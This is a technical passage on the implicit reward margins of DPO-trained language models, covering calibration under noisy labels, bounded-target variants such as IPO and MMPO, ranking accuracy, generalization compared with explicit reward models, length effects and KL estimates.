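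Im and Li analyse two kinds of label noise. In the first, a fixed share ε of labels flip at random. In the second, annotators choose by a Bradley-Terry model with the same noise scale for every pair. Their theory covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, before the loss has fallen far. This is closer to how developers fine-tune language models than the usual assumption of full convergence. In their setting, the preferred response is one of two tokens, and the model's internal representations of the prompts cluster around two directions, one for each token.

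If the clusters are well separated and the dataset is large enough, almost no new pairs get a margin with the wrong sign, even at fairly high flip rates. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as the dataset grows. At exactly one half, the labels carry no information and the expected error is 50%. When the clusters overlap more, reaching the same accuracy takes many more examples. Im and Li also trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on noisy versions of Anthropic's persona datasets, and found that the loss of accuracy depended on how the data were distributed.

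The guarantee covers only the sign of the margin, which is enough for ranking but not for measuring confidence. After training on labels with 25% flipped, a model could rank nearly every new pair correctly and still have an implied probability of 99.9% on pairs where careful annotators split 95 to 5.

### How to test calibration

*RewardUQ* (2026) states the standard definition of calibration for preferences: for every value of *p*, among all pairs with an implied probability of *p*, annotators should prefer the response in question with frequency *p*. To test this, we need pairs that the model hasn't trained on. We compute $\sigma(m)$ for each pair, sort the pairs into bins such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compare the average implied probability in each bin with the observed frequency. A reliability diagram plots these two values against each other, and a calibrated model's points lie on the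 diagonal.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{freq}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\,\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ pairs fall in bin $b$, $\mathrm{freq}_b$ is the observed frequency and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ the average implied probability. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 60% on 400 pairs and ranks 58% of them correctly, and has an average confidence of 95% on another 600 and ranks 75% of them correctly. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.128.

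An easy mistake is to always put the chosen response first when computing the margin. The first response then wins every time, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a related problem. Its reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range because the preferred item always came second in its dataset. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* avoids this by ordering the two responses without using the label, for example by a hash of their text.

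One label per pair is enough for a binned calibration check, but errors within a bin can cancel out. If annotators split 95 to 5 on half the pairs in a bin and 45 to 55 on the rest, an implied probability of 70% for every pair looks perfectly calibrated. Several labels per pair would reveal these errors. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that the vote share among $n$ randomly drawn annotators is an unbiased estimate of the true preference probability $p$, with variance $p(1-p)/n$. For a 70% preference, the standard deviation is 46 percentage points with one annotator and 23 with four. Even four votes give only a rough estimate for a single pair, though they are useful across many pairs.

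Suitable data are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each labeled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts disagree with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) reports that the majority averages 63% of annotators in its version of MultiPref and 84% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. These shares correspond to margins of roughly 0.5 and 1.7, so a model whose margins on MultiPref are typically 3 or more is almost certainly overconfident.

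The simplest correction for an overconfident model is temperature scaling. We divide every margin by one number $T$, chosen to minimize the logistic loss on held-out labels. For example, if pairs with a margin of 3 have the correct order only 75% of the time, a $T$ of about 2.7 brings their margin down to 1.10, which corresponds to a probability of 75%. The signs don't change, so accuracy stays the same. Since the margin is β times the log-ratio difference, dividing it by $T$ is the same as computing it with β/$T$ instead of the β used in training.

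A single temperature can't correct every error. In the ECE example, the 95% group needs $T$ = 2.7 but the 60% group needs only 1.3, so applying 2.7 to both would make the 60% group underconfident. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the right correction for a separate reward model can also differ between a coding question and a creative writing prompt. The correction also goes out of date as a policy trains, and a DPO policy's margins change with every update, so the temperature has to be fitted again for each checkpoint.

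### What the measurements show

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) appears to contain the only published calibration measurement of DPO's implicit rewards. It trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses that GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10, and tested the model on the part of the RewardBench benchmark that draws on older preference datasets. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.198, so the implied probability was off by about 20 percentage points on average.

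The reliability diagram shows overconfidence in some bins and underconfidence in others, so single labels can't fully explain the miscalibration. The training labels came from GPT-4, while the test pairs came from other datasets with different annotators and kinds of prompt. The model ranked only 58% of these pairs correctly, so there was little justification for high confidence. A fairer test of the single-label problem would use new pairs from the training distribution, each labeled by several annotators.

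Kim and colleagues tracked average margins on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The margins rose gradually for two epochs and then sharply in the third, as we would expect from memorization.

Newer work measures the calibration of related quantities. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), by Thies, Bengs and colleagues, tests separate reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Well-calibrated models tend to be accurate too, though the correlation is weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small error there can ruin an answer. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.101 for DPO, but this figure is based on the confidence of verifiers and judges rather than on reward margins, so it does not show an improvement on 0.198.

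*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO makes the probability a model assigns to its own output overconfident, because the loss rewards a relative preference and not accurate output probabilities. A model's preference probabilities could be well calibrated while its output probabilities are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### Finite targets and what they mean

Several methods replace the infinite target with a finite one. The table lists each method's target margin for a pair with one label, and the probability implied by applying the logistic function to that margin.

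| Method | Target margin | Implied probability | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | 100% | The single label |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 90% | The developer's choice of ε |
| IPO | 0.5 | 62% | A constant in the loss |
| MMPO | γ × rating gap | Varies by pair | Ratings and the choice of γ |
| Reward model distillation | Reward model's difference | Varies by pair | The reward model |

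Label smoothing treats every label as though it had a probability ε of being wrong. Mitchell proposed its use with DPO in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. The loss for a pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

This is the loss for annotators who split $1-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, so the margin that minimizes it is $\ln\big((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\big)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that is ln 9 = 2.20, and if the margin goes higher, the gradient reduces it. But the target is 90% for every pair, whether the choice was obvious or nearly even. If a model already estimates preferences correctly by pooling similar pairs, smoothing also makes it underconfident, turning a 70% preference into 66%. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, smoothing lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MT-bench, a set of questions that GPT-4 grades out of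 10, from 7.40 to 7.12.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

In IPO, the target log-ratio difference is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5, so β controls how far the policy moves from the reference (the IPO paper uses τ for β). With two responses, a uniform reference and a unanimous preference, DPO converges to a probability of 100% for the preferred response at every β. IPO converges to 99.3% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10.

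After multiplication by β, IPO's target margin is 0.5 whatever the value of β. The logistic function turns this into 62%, which doesn't reflect how many annotators agreed. If a share η of annotators choose A over B and neither response appears in other pairs, the IPO loss is lowest at a margin of η − ½, so adding one half to the margin gives that share. A 7 to 3 split produces a margin of 0.2, which converts to 70%. A single label produces a margin of 0.5, which converts to 100%, so IPO limits the policy's movement without providing any more information about disagreement. When responses appear in several comparisons, the ideal margin is the difference between their average win rates.

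The original paper demonstrates IPO's advantage on small examples with three or four responses. When Kim and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with IPO, it scored 6.50 on MT-bench, below both the DPO version and the model before preference training, which scored 6.84. This result covers only one model and one dataset, but it shows that a bounded margin doesn't guarantee better responses.

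Kim and colleagues propose Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), which gives each pair its own target probability. When responses have ratings, MMPO sets the target to $\sigma(\gamma \times \text{rating gap})$ and trains on that soft label instead of treating the preference as certain. In their illustration, a gap of 9 points becomes a 95% preference and a gap of 3 becomes 70%. The method cut the ECE from 0.198 to 0.097 and raised the MT-bench score from 7.40 to 7.53. The gain was larger with human feedback from Reddit votes, where DPO scored 6.49 and MMPO scored 7.23.

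The soft labels are still not measured preference frequencies. Kim and colleagues chose γ by its effect on validation accuracy, and raising γ from 0.5 to 2.2 moves the target for a 3-point gap from 82% to 99.9%. MMPO also assumes that people agree more when one response is much better, which fails for pairs like the earlier one, whose responses differ only by a spelling mistake.

Fisch and colleagues instead use what they call distillation. They train a separate reward model, then use a squared loss to fit the policy's margin to the difference between the rewards that model gives the two responses. Developers can compute the rewards once, before training the policy, so the method keeps most of DPO's simplicity. A more cautious version uses a family of plausible reward models and optimizes for the worst case among them. Both versions performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data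 and better on biased data.

After distillation, the margin is about as calibrated as the reward model behind it. That model learned from the same single labels, so its rewards are finite only because of regularization or early stopping. The advantage of distillation is that developers can test the reward model on held-out annotations and apply temperature scaling before using its rewards to train the policy. *Cal-DPO* (2024) similarly adds a term to the DPO loss that pulls each implicit reward towards a known reward. "Calibrated" in its full title means matching those known rewards, which gives accurate preference probabilities only if the known rewards also give accurate probabilities.

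If a dataset has several annotators per pair, their vote share can serve as the soft label. But a small panel may be unanimous, which makes the target margin infinite again. If 70% of people prefer A, four annotators will all agree about 25% of the time. Adding one imaginary vote to each side keeps the target finite. Four votes to none then count as five to one, for a margin of 1.61, and a single vote counts as two to one, for a margin of 0.69.

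## How well the margin judges pairs it was not trained on

DPO can fit nearly every training pair, so new pairs are a better test of a model's judgment. Most experiments report implicit reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, which is a less demanding test than calibration. Papers also report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. A pair can count as correct on one measure and incorrect on the other, because the margin measures change from the reference model, while the ranking depends only on the trained policy's probabilities.

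### Confident margins on pairs the policy ranks wrongly

Let $c$ be the reference model's own preference for the rejected response, in nats:

$$c = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

The definition of the margin then gives the policy's log-odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{m}{\beta} - c$$

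The policy ranks the chosen response first only if the log-ratio difference $m/\beta$ exceeds $c$, which means the margin has to exceed $\beta c$.

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −100. Then $c$ is 20 nats, and at β = 0.1 the margin has to exceed 2 before the trained model makes the chosen response likelier. If training stops at a margin of 1.5, the implied preference probability is 82%, but the log-ratio difference is only 15 nats. The rejected response is still 5 nats ahead, which makes it about 148 times likelier ($e^5$), down from about 485 million times before training.

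| Reference's preference for the rejected response | Margin needed at β = 0.1 | Implied probability at that margin | Loss at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 5 nats | 0.5 | 62% | 0.474 |
| 20 nats | 2 | 88% | 0.127 |
| 60 nats | 6 | 99.75% | 0.002 |

The wrong ranking isn't necessarily a training failure. If 82% of annotators prefer the chosen response, the ideal margin is 1.5, and the optimal policy still favours the rejected response. The optimal policy would favour the chosen response only if more than 88% of annotators preferred it. The margin can also be negative when the policy favours the chosen response. If the reference favours the chosen response by 20 nats and training cuts that lead to 10, the margin is −1 and the implied probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response is 27%, but the policy is still 22,000 times more likely to write it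 than the rejected one.

Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, reaches the same conclusion with a simplified loss that is zero whenever the margin is positive. If the reference prefers the rejected response, the policy can reach zero loss by preferring it only slightly less. He also notes that the required shift depends on how sharply the reference separates the responses. If the reference had the same ranking but twice the gap, the margin needed in the example would double to 4. His claim that DPO learns mostly from pairs the reference already ranks correctly doesn't apply to the real loss, because every pair starts with the same loss and gradient weight, whichever response the reference prefers.

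Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider ranking accuracy the more important measure in practice, because developers sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference. That is a good reason to use it for studying what a model will write. It has a serious flaw for judging responses, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. The log-probabilities of −120 and −100 could belong to responses of 240 and 200 tokens that both average −0.5 per token under the reference model. The margin subtracts these reference log-probabilities as a baseline.

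Some published scores for DPO models are ranking accuracies, though they aren't labeled as such. When a model's reference isn't available, *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets the reference probability to 1 for every response, so the score depends only on the policy's probability.

### How rarely DPO reverses a ranking

Chen, Malladi and their co-authors measured the ranking accuracy of four open models on validation data from AlpacaFarm, a set of comparisons between responses to instructions. They also calculated the ranking accuracy that an optimal policy would have, using the reference model's probabilities, the share of annotators who made each choice, and β. The result depends on β, so they tried a range of values and reported the median. The length-normalized columns use each response's average log-probability per token.

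| Model | Ranking accuracy | Median ideal | Length-normalized accuracy | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Actual accuracy falls 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal accuracy. Accuracies below 50% probably reflect response length, since annotators tend to choose the longer response. But normalizing for length brings the models' accuracy to only 53% or 54%, barely better than guessing.

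The ideal figures are probably too high. Where all annotators agreed, the calculation uses a share just below 100%, but agreement among a few annotators is weak evidence for a preference that strong. Raising odds that high to the power 1/β can reverse almost any ranking by the reference model in the optimal policy.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 training pairs during training. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, validation loss was lowest when DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Loss still fell and margins still grew on most pairs, including many that stayed in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun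 to overfit.

The pairs that were hardest to correct had much longer responses. This fits the formula for $c$, because small differences per token add up to a large gap over a long response. These models are from 2024 or earlier and the training runs used one dataset, but the condition $m > \beta c$ follows from algebra, so it holds for any model.

### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

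Ranking accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether the margin measures preference well. The natural comparison is with an explicit reward model, the separate model that scores responses in RLHF. It can be trained on the same pairs with the same loss, so the only difference is how it computes the reward.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, made this comparison with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained models on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Arena, a dataset of chatbot comparisons. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets covering chat, web-based question answering and summarization.

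On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward more accurate in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Lin and colleagues found that the implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average under these shifts, and by 7% at most. It was often less accurate than the explicit reward on the other datasets even when it had been more accurate on the held-out pairs.

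Those datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so two more tests with Gemma 2B each changed only one of the two. In the test of new prompts, the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, with labels from the same annotators. In the test of new responses, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama 3 8B wrote the responses and GPT-4 chose between them. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

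Even a modest gap of 3% can matter when developers use the rewards to label more training data. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on new responses from the policy, labeled by either the explicit or the implicit reward model. The final model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's, up from 10.1% before the extra rounds.

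*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, found a larger difference. The implicit reward of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 DPO model scored 55.4 on average, compared with 64.7 for an explicit reward model from the same Llama 3.1 family and 70.0 for a newer one built on Qwen3. These models were trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed to the reward type alone.

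### Why wording matters so much

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on the exact tokens in a response. The paper examines how one update on a training pair changes the reward of another response.

A language model first turns a text into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that captures much of its meaning. An explicit reward model multiplies that list by a set of learned weights. If only those weights change, an update on chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$ changes the reward of a new response $\bar y$ in proportion to

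$$\mathbf{h}_{\bar y} \cdot (\mathbf{h}_{y_w} - \mathbf{h}_{y_l})$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the representation of the prompt and response together. A paraphrase of the chosen response has a similar representation, so its reward rises too, even if it shares no words with the original.

In an implicit reward, the tokens themselves enter the calculation. The simplest case has one prompt and responses of one token. Let $p(v)$ be the policy's probability for token $v$. An update that raises the log-probability of token $b$ changes that of token $a$ in proportion to

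$$\rho(a,b) = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)^2$$

where the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Suppose the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. Raising "yes" has a coefficient of 0.42 for "yes" itself and −0.48 for "certainly". The two words mean the same thing here, but the probabilities of all tokens must add up to one, so they compete. The better "certainly" would have fitted, the more it loses.

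For longer responses, the calculation adds up terms like this over every pair of token positions, weighting each term by how similar the two contexts are. Rewarding one good answer can therefore lower the reward of another good answer that is worded differently.

Razin and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which the hidden representations stay fixed, every response is a single token, and both the implicit reward and an explicit reward model can fit the training data perfectly. They prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at exactly 50%, however long training lasts. Each token has its own output weights, which training on other tokens never changes. The log-probabilities of two unseen tokens can still change, but they change by the same amount, so the margin between them stays at zero. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs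 correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

Im and Li's guarantee for new pairs doesn't contradict this result, because it covers new prompts with the same two possible responses.

### Paraphrases, translations and new domains

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction in a small experiment on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They took statements from a personality dataset and wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained the models to prefer agreement. The explicit reward models and the implicit rewards both ranked every pair of original responses correctly, even for new statements. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

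An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned something that reversed the ranking. The wording is a likely reason. Both paraphrased agreements begin with "My response would be", and two of the four original disagreements also begin with "My". Training that makes "My" less likely as an opening would penalize the new agreements for their first word. The test is artificial, with 50 passes over 80 prompts and only eight distinct responses, but it shows that surface wording can completely override meaning.

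Razin and colleagues also tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data. They trained one set on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and the other on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated the UltraFeedback test responses. The table gives average accuracies for some of the tests.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
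|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
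| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Both kinds of reward fitted more than 99% of their training pairs, so the differences come from generalization. For the UltraFeedback models, the average training loss was below 0.04, which implies probabilities of about 96% or more on the training pairs. On new pairs from the same dataset, the implicit rewards ranked only 65% correctly.

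An implicit reward trained on general chat ranks 74% of RewardBench's maths pairs correctly, while one trained on maths solutions ranks only 52% correctly. The maths-trained reward apparently learned the wording of correct solutions in its own training dataset, which did not help it rank solutions from another. The explicit reward models transferred almost perfectly between the two maths datasets.

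Lin and colleagues found the two rewards equally accurate on familiar data, but Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points. Razin and colleagues used a smaller training set and made more passes over it, which may explain the difference, since both encourage memorization.

### Explanations that the experiments rule out

Before this work, a common explanation was that an explicit reward model only has to recognize a good response, while the DPO policy that defines the implicit reward also has to learn to write one, which is often harder.

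Razin and colleagues prove that a policy can judge answers accurately without becoming good at generating correct ones. Its implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while its total probability of answering correctly grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the policy could judge perfectly and still answer correctly only about once in 45 million. At β = 0.01, the value in their experiments, the factor is $e^{100}$, so the bound alone barely limits how often the policy answers correctly.

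The experiment is more convincing. Each prompt described a network of ten points, and the model had to recognize a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, in large networks, hard to find. A 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Razin and colleagues also sampled one route from the policy for each network, and none was correct.

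They also tested two other possible causes with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. An implicit reward uses the model's representations at every token, while a standard explicit reward uses only the last. Averaging over all tokens in the explicit model didn't remove its advantage. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability, and dropping that term didn't remove the advantage either.

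### How length alone creates confidence

A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, as *Se-DPO* (2026) notes, so small changes accumulate over a long text. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05 nats, which is only enough to move a token's probability from 50% to 52.6%. If the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one 200, their log-ratios are 20 and 10 nats. The difference is 10 nats, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 1 and the implied preference probability is 73%, solely because the chosen response is longer.

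Doubling the length of both responses raises the apparent confidence in the longer one to 88%. If every token instead loses 0.05 nats of log-probability, the margin at the original lengths is −1 and the model appears to be 73% confident in the shorter response.

Dividing each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its response would make the margin in this example zero. But ordinary DPO uses the summed log-ratios in its loss, so the logistic function of a length-normalized margin is not the preference probability that training fitted.

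Length also makes accuracy harder to interpret. If annotators usually choose the longer response, a margin that mostly measures length will rank many pairs correctly. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the chosen response is shorter would reveal this.

### When the model's own verdict disagrees

A DPO model can also judge a pair by reading both responses and stating which is better. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them as a judge and then trains on its own preferences with DPO. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran three rounds of this training with Mistral 7B and compared the judge's verdicts with the implicit reward.

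The two disagreed on about half the pairs in every round, about as often as two coin flips would. The rate was between 48% and 50% on pairs the model had just trained on and between 50% and 52% on new ones.

The disagreement is more likely due to errors by the judge than to errors in the implicit reward. The judge's accuracy on RewardBench was only about 50%, no better than guessing, so it would disagree with even a perfect reward about half the time. The training pairs also suggest that the judge is at fault. DPO fitted the implicit reward to labels from the previous round's judge, so the disagreement on those pairs mostly reflects differences between the new judge's labels and the old one's.

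Labelling the preference pairs with the implicit reward instead of the judge also produced a better final model, with a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo of 14.2% compared with 10.7%. With labels from an external reward model, the win rate was 15.9%.

Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy was higher on pairs where the two verdicts agreed. For example, if one verdict is right 70% of the time, the other 60%, and their errors are independent, they are right on 78% of the pairs on which they agree. If the second is right only 50% of the time, agreement leaves the accuracy at 70%. Agreement is therefore useful only if both verdicts are better than chance and don't make the same errors. Length is an obvious source of shared errors, because both kinds of internal reward tend to favour longer responses, so Zhou and colleagues subtract a penalty for it.

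### Where the implicit reward does well

The margin's clearest successes are on new domains. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, the implicit reward beat the explicit one on code by 8 points after training on chat and by 14 after training on maths. After chat training, it also led by 22 points on RewardBench's maths pairs. Each test had only 200 pairs, too few for small differences to mean much, but these differences are large. They leave the cause to future work. Lin and colleagues found no comparable advantage, perhaps because their main tests stayed within chat, question answering and summaries.

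The implicit reward can also score parts of a response, since summing the log-ratios of the tokens in one step of a solution gives a reward for that step. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), this requires only a label for whether the whole solution is correct, whereas an explicit step-level reward model usually needs each step annotated.

However, the whole-response label constrains only the total log-ratio across steps. Moving a nat from one step to another leaves the loss unchanged, so the division between steps depends on how the model generalizes. *Se-DPO* compared token rewards during training with those at the end of the run. The overall ranking of tokens moved steadily closer to the final one, but the 20% of tokens with the largest rewards had limited overlap with the final top 20%. An early checkpoint is therefore a poor guide to which tokens will have the largest rewards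 at the end of training.

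## When the margin measures distance from the reference model

If a pair's log-ratio difference is 5 nats, training has multiplied the policy's odds of writing the chosen response rather than the rejected one by $e^5$, or about 148. This is exact for that pair, but a distance between two models depends on every response they could write, and a preference dataset contains very few of them. How well margins measure the overall distance depends on where the dataset's responses came from.

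### Three kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" can mean three different things in DPO:

- Policy shift is the difference between the policy and its reference. It is zero at the start and changes with every update.
- Response shift is the difference between the responses in the training data and those the reference would write. It exists before training begins.
- Prompt shift is the difference between the training prompts and the prompts people send later.

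The margin directly reflects only policy shift. Suppose a much stronger model wrote the training responses, and the reference model gives them an average log-probability of −300, compared with −100 for its own answers to the same prompts. The response shift is large, but every margin is zero at the start of training because the policy is a copy of the reference. Initial margins are also zero on prompts in a language the dataset doesn't contain. Later in training, the margin on a new prompt reflects how much the policy's odds between the two responses have changed, not how unusual the prompt is.

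Measuring the effect of prompt shift therefore requires a different test. Rafailov and colleagues gave news articles to policies that had learned to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to those in the news dataset 36% of the time, compared with 26% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

### Why developers fine-tune the reference on chosen responses

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, annotators compare them, and training starts from the same reference, so there is no response shift. Developers who reuse a public dataset often don't have the model that generated its responses. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues use a reference fine-tuned on the chosen responses. Fine-tuning raises the probability of those responses, which makes the reference a better approximation of the missing model.

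Without this step, DPO would mostly adjust the relative odds of texts that the policy rarely generates. Its effect on the texts the policy does generate would depend on how the policy generalizes.

The remedy is only partial, because the reference model is trained on the chosen responses and may still assign very low probability to the rejected ones. The remedy also changes what the margin measures, because the policy starts from the fine-tuned model and the margin therefore excludes the movement from the original model to the fine-tuned one.

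### Reverse and forward KL

The two usual measures of policy shift are both averages of the log-ratio $h_\theta$, taken over different samples:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[h_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

The left-hand quantity is reverse KL, the penalty in the RLHF objective, and the right-hand quantity is forward KL. In practice we also average over prompts. Reverse KL is large when the policy often generates responses to which the reference assigns very low probability. Forward KL is large when the policy almost never generates responses that the reference often generates.

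In the earlier example, training moved A, B and C from probabilities of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 to 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60. Reverse KL is 0.36 × 0.588 − 0.04 × 1.609 = 0.147 nats, and forward KL is 0.2 × (1.609 − 0.588) = 0.204 nats. Both are far below the log-ratio difference of 2.197 between A and B, partly because the policy produces C most of the time, and C's probability hasn't changed. If training had instead moved all of B's probability to A, reverse KL would be only 0.277 nats, but forward KL would be infinite.

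### Derivation for pairs sampled from the reference

Suppose the reference writes both responses of a pair independently, and an annotator then chooses between them. The choice determines which response is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but doesn't affect the sum of their log-ratios. The average sum is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) + h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] = -2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

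Training logs already contain the two numbers needed to calculate forward KL, the average chosen reward and the average rejected reward. If β = 0.1 and these rewards are −0.6 and −1.4, the log-ratios average −6 and −14 nats. Their sum is −20, and forward KL is half of that with the sign reversed, or 10 nats. Their difference, 8 nats, is the average increase in the log-probability of the chosen responses relative to the rejected ones. Another policy could have the same difference and a different sum, so equal margins don't imply equal KL.

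The calculation requires held-out pairs. Averages over training pairs would be misleading, because training moves the policy more on those pairs than on other samples from the reference model.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) estimate forward KL from the chosen responses alone. They reason that a reference model fine-tuned on the chosen responses should write similar ones, so the average chosen log-ratio is roughly the negative of the forward KL. In the example, this gives a forward KL of 6 nats instead of 10.

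Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) dispute the assumption behind this estimate in *The Importance of Online Data*. They consider it more realistic to assume that the reference model's responses resemble the whole dataset, both chosen and rejected. In that case, the chosen responses are a selected half of the reference model's output, and their average log-ratio is half the average difference minus the forward KL. Estimating forward KL from the chosen responses alone would then understate it by 4 nats in the example. We can't tell which figure is right without knowing where the responses came from.

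### Derivation for responses from two sources

Now suppose the current policy writes every chosen response and the reference writes every rejected one. The average chosen log-ratio is then reverse KL, and the average rejected log-ratio is minus the forward KL. Subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

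When the chosen responses are sampled from the policy and the rejected ones from the reference model, the average margin divided by β measures the distance between the two models. It equals the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. For the policy that moved to probabilities of 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60, the sum is 0.147 + 0.204 = 0.35 nats. If the sources are swapped, the result is −0.35. The equality holds only for the policy that generated the chosen responses, so developers have to collect new ones after further training.

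In most datasets with two sources, however, two fixed models wrote the responses. The earlier result from Pukdee and colleagues gives the ideal reward here as the log of how many times more likely the chosen source is to write a response than the rejected source. The average margin of a perfectly fitted policy is therefore the sum of the two KL divergences between the sources, whatever the reference is, so it reflects how easy the sources are to tell apart. If that sum is 3 nats, the average margin is 3, and the policy's average log-ratio difference on those pairs is 6 nats at β = 0.5 and 30 at β = 0.1.

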